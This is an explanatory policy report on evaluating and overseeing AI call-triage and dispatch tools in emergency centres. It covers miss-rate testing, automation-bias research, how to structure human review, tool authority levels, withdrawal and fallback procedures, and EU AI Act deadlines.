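Even a good tool can fail this test. A tool that misses one urgent call in 200 has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a miss. After a single miss, the centre would need about 475 urgent calls in total to show a miss rate below 1%.

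A limit of 1% may also be the wrong standard. The Copenhagen software missed 15% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers missed 22.5%, so neither would meet it. For a tool that assists staff, it makes more sense to ask whether patients do better when staff have it.

The calculation assumes that future calls resemble the test calls, and in a new kind of disaster they will not. Fifteen thousand calls from ordinary weeks may not include anyone trapped in an attic by floodwater. Adding 300 calls from one flood would help less than adding 300 from different floods, because they would share the same noise, place names and vocabulary. The result is also much weaker for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 urgent callers in the test spoke Spanish, the upper limit on the miss rate for Spanish speakers is about 10%. The count should start again after any software update that changes how the tool sorts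 calls, because the miss rate may change too.

A centre can reduce this uncertainty by testing the tool on recordings from disasters elsewhere and on scripted calls, read by actors, about hazards the centre has never faced. Some uncertainty will remain, so when an unfamiliar disaster begins, the tool should go back to only giving advice until staff have checked its first results.

### Why people accept wrong advice

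Many suppliers promise that a person will check the output. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their results overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong advice overturned an estimate they had got right on their own. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

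People rely on advice even more when they have little other information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed volunteers a rapid series of pictures marked as containing enemies or civilians. The volunteers then had to recall how one picture had been marked and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot that had told them it could be wrong agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, close to guessing.

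Training does not remove the risk that people will follow an AI tool's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors given suggestions with planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those given unaltered suggestions.

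Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and a successful pilot could have the same effect on control room staff.

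There is also contrary evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their own. That should reassure an official a little, though the radiologists were also experts reading familiar kinds of images.

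Dispatchers in Copenhagen had the opposite problem and missed 22 cardiac arrests even though the software had alerted them. Of the alerts they were shown, 82% were false, and people who see more than four false alarms for every real one learn to discount them. The alerts came about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest, so lateness does not explain the trial's disappointing result.

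### When human review catches errors

Review works best when the reviewer has evidence that did not come from the tool. A dispatcher who hears the caller gasping can reject a "low urgency" rating, but a supervisor who reads only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently. Showing reviewers the AI's explanation does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

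Reviewers also need an easy way to disagree with the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If staff can accept a priority with one click but must write a reason to reject it, they will accept priorities they should reject when they are busy. Accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort, and staff can add reasons after the shift.

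The wording of a tool's advice can also bias the people who use it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line. Participants chose whether to send medical help or, if they thought the man in crisis might turn violent, call the police. Without AI, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. Some participants then received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the advice was to call the police, both groups became more likely to do so for African-American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions showed no such bias. An emergency tool should therefore report what it detected, such as "caller may have said 'not breathing'", and leave the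 dispatcher to choose the response.

Human review doesn't catch errors if staff approve a tool's suggestions automatically. If a log shows that staff approved 99.8% of suggestions, the tool may be excellent, or staff may not be reading them. The agency can test which is true by planting errors in a drill. If staff catch 12 of 20, the agency should assume that they will also miss many of the tool's real errors.

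Human review can also add errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. Suppose staff reviewed 1,000 recommendations at these rates, 50 were wrong, and every rejection of a right one led to a wrong decision. They would let 25 errors through and create about 158 new ones. Under these conditions, review would reduce errors only if the tool were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Dispatchers should do better than people reading written cases, because they can ask the caller another question. An agency should still count how often staff reject right recommendations as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

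### How much a tool may do on its own

How much authority a tool should have depends on how easily staff can reverse its action and how long a proper check takes.

| Authority | When it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The action is hard to reverse and a proper check takes many minutes or a visit | Ending a search; declaring a building safe |
| Action after approval | The action is hard to reverse, but a person can check it in seconds or a few minutes | Sending a phone alert; committing the last free ambulance |
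| Action with later review | Staff can undo the action before it does much harm, and waiting would cost more | Transcribing a call; moving a waiting call up the queue |

The same action can move between rows during one night. In the Copenhagen trial, if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as emergencies, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Automatic dispatch might be worth it when ambulances are idle, since a dispatcher can call back a crew that isn't needed. During a flood, those crews would have other patients waiting, so a person should approve each dispatch.

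The risk also depends on whether a tool moves a call up or down the queue. Moving a call up by mistake usually makes other callers wait a little longer, while moving one down may leave a dying person unanswered. A centre can reasonably let a tool move calls up without approval and forbid it from moving them down. The centre still has to monitor callers at the back of the queue, because moving one call up pushes others down.

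Some actions are irreversible and too urgent for any check, such as a warning sent seconds before a flood wave arrives. For these, officials have to approve the exact trigger, the area and the template in advance.

### Withdrawing a tool and working without it

The conditions for withdrawing a tool need to be numerical, because after a public launch people will find reasons to keep using it. Withdrawing a tool after its first missed emergency would eventually rule out every tool, since all of them, like all dispatchers, will miss one at some point. Suppose the agreed limit is a 1% miss rate and the centre handles 300 urgent calls a quarter. A tool exactly at the limit would miss three calls a quarter on average, and seven or more in only about 3% of quarters, so seven misses in a quarter is a reasonable point at which to suspend it.

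The agency should also suspend the tool immediately, whatever the count, if a data feed stops without a warning on the screen, if there are signs of tampering, or if several misses involve the same language or neighbourhood. The duty supervisor needs the authority to switch the tool off at any hour without calling a meeting, and the contract should let the agency stop using it without a penalty.

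Tools also stop working. In the Copenhagen trial, the software processed only about 75% of emergency calls because of downtime, even though the city is rich and no disaster was under way. Jensen and colleagues found that most emergency management products need a continuous internet connection and that one in five depends on another product. A hurricane that brings down phone masts could therefore disable a tool just as calls peak.

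A supervisor can practise the fallback by cutting the connection halfway through an exercise without warning the staff, who then work from paper call cards, printed maps with street names and a radio. The supervisor should record how long the staff take to notice, how many calls they lose in the changeover, and whether anyone can still find the list of people awaiting rescue. If that list exists only inside the tool, the centre needs a printout or a copy on a battery-powered laptop, updated perhaps every 15 minutes. When the tool comes back, someone has to enter what happened during the outage before anyone relies on its map.

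Switching a tool off may not remove its influence on staff. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making the same type of error after the help ended. The participants were doing an unfamiliar task in an experiment, so experienced dispatchers may be less affected. After withdrawing a tool for a systematic mistake, a supervisor should tell staff what the mistake was and check the next few shifts for it. Regular shifts without the tool would also keep staff skills in use and let the agency compare current performance with and without it.

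### The rules for emergency tools

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, prioritize dispatches, or triage emergency patients. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. Triage software that counts as a medical device may have a separate deadline of August 2, 2028.

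The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives public authorities longer to comply for systems already in use, until August 2, 2030, unless a system's design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. An agency that installs a call-ranking tool today could use it for more than three years before the high-risk duties apply. Callers would face the same risks during that time, so the later deadline is a poor reason to rush the installation.

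The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of where the line falls:

| Tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge its severity | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
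| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts floods or fires without deciding where to send crews | Not high-risk |
| Interprets weather risks in advance for a commander who decides where to place crews | Exempt, as preparatory work |

The difference between the second and fourth rows is small. Software that prints "chest pain" in a transcript is not high-risk, but it probably is if it turns the words red to mark the call as life-threatening. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* adds that one high-risk module can make a combined system high-risk, so a buyer should ask again whether the system is high-risk whenever a supplier adds a feature. The draft does not discuss the ranking of rescue pleas on social media. These posts are not calls to an emergency centre, but a tool that uses them to decide where boats go first seems to be setting dispatch priorities.

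A high-risk tool stays in that class even if a person approves its output, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk tools and specifically mentions automation bias. Agencies that use these tools must also assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

American guidance is less demanding. CISA has published an infographic for emergency call centres that covers uses of AI and related cybersecurity questions. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, presents AI triage as a way to relieve staff during surges. These documents can help a county list its options, but the county must still set its own pass mark. It could borrow the European list of high-risk uses to decide which tools need the full nine steps.

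### Using a tool now or waiting for more evidence

The argument for early use starts with how badly the present system can fail. NTIA points out that when calls surge and staff are short, every call waits in the same queue regardless of urgency. Two dispatchers in Kerr County faced hundreds of flood calls in a few hours, and an imperfect tool might have found some of the worst ones sooner. Demand is also rising. The Markle Foundation reports that billion-dollar disasters in the United States increased from about six a year in the 2000s to about 24 a year between 2020 and 2024. An agency that waits for perfect evidence will handle several of these disasters with its current methods.

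People who favor waiting can point out that a tool can test well and still change nothing, as in Copenhagen, or make good staff perform worse, as with the radiologists. A weak tool also uses money and training time that could have gone to another dispatcher. And while one tired dispatcher affects one shift, a software error can repeat across every call in a county before anyone notices the pattern.

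Much of this disagreement is about what the tool would replace. Even a mediocre tool that takes an address may help if no one would otherwise answer the call, so New Orleans' plan is sensible in using AI only when every operator is busy. But if a trained dispatcher would answer in five seconds, the tool has to do better than that dispatcher. Early use is therefore easiest to justify for overflow calls, transcripts and drafts, and hardest for anything that overrules a person already listening.

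For the uses in between, an agency can test a tool while introducing it by using it on a randomly chosen half of calls. Suppose a tool would prevent four deaths a year if it works and cause two if it misleads staff. Compared with full use, a one-year trial on half the calls would prevent two fewer deaths if the tool works and cause one fewer if it misleads staff. The trial would also give the agency a chance to discover any harm before it continued for years. These numbers are invented, and few centres could detect a difference of two deaths, but centres can measure earlier outcomes, such as how many emergencies staff recognise and how soon responders leave.

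The most useful evidence would be a trial of that kind during a real surge, with results broken down by language and type of emergency. If staff with the tool reached urgent callers sooner than staff without it, and missed no more of them, delaying its adoption would be hard to defend. If the gain appeared only on quiet days, or staff accepted most of the planted errors, the agency should limit the tool to giving advice or reject it.

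Small counties cannot produce this evidence alone, but they can pool their calls. Ten centres that each take 10,000 calls a year would together reach 15,000 in about eight weeks. Jensen and colleagues propose a national clearinghouse that would evaluate products independently and supply model contract terms. Each county would still have to test the tool on local accents and place names and check its own fallback, which takes far fewer calls than proving a miss rate below 1%.
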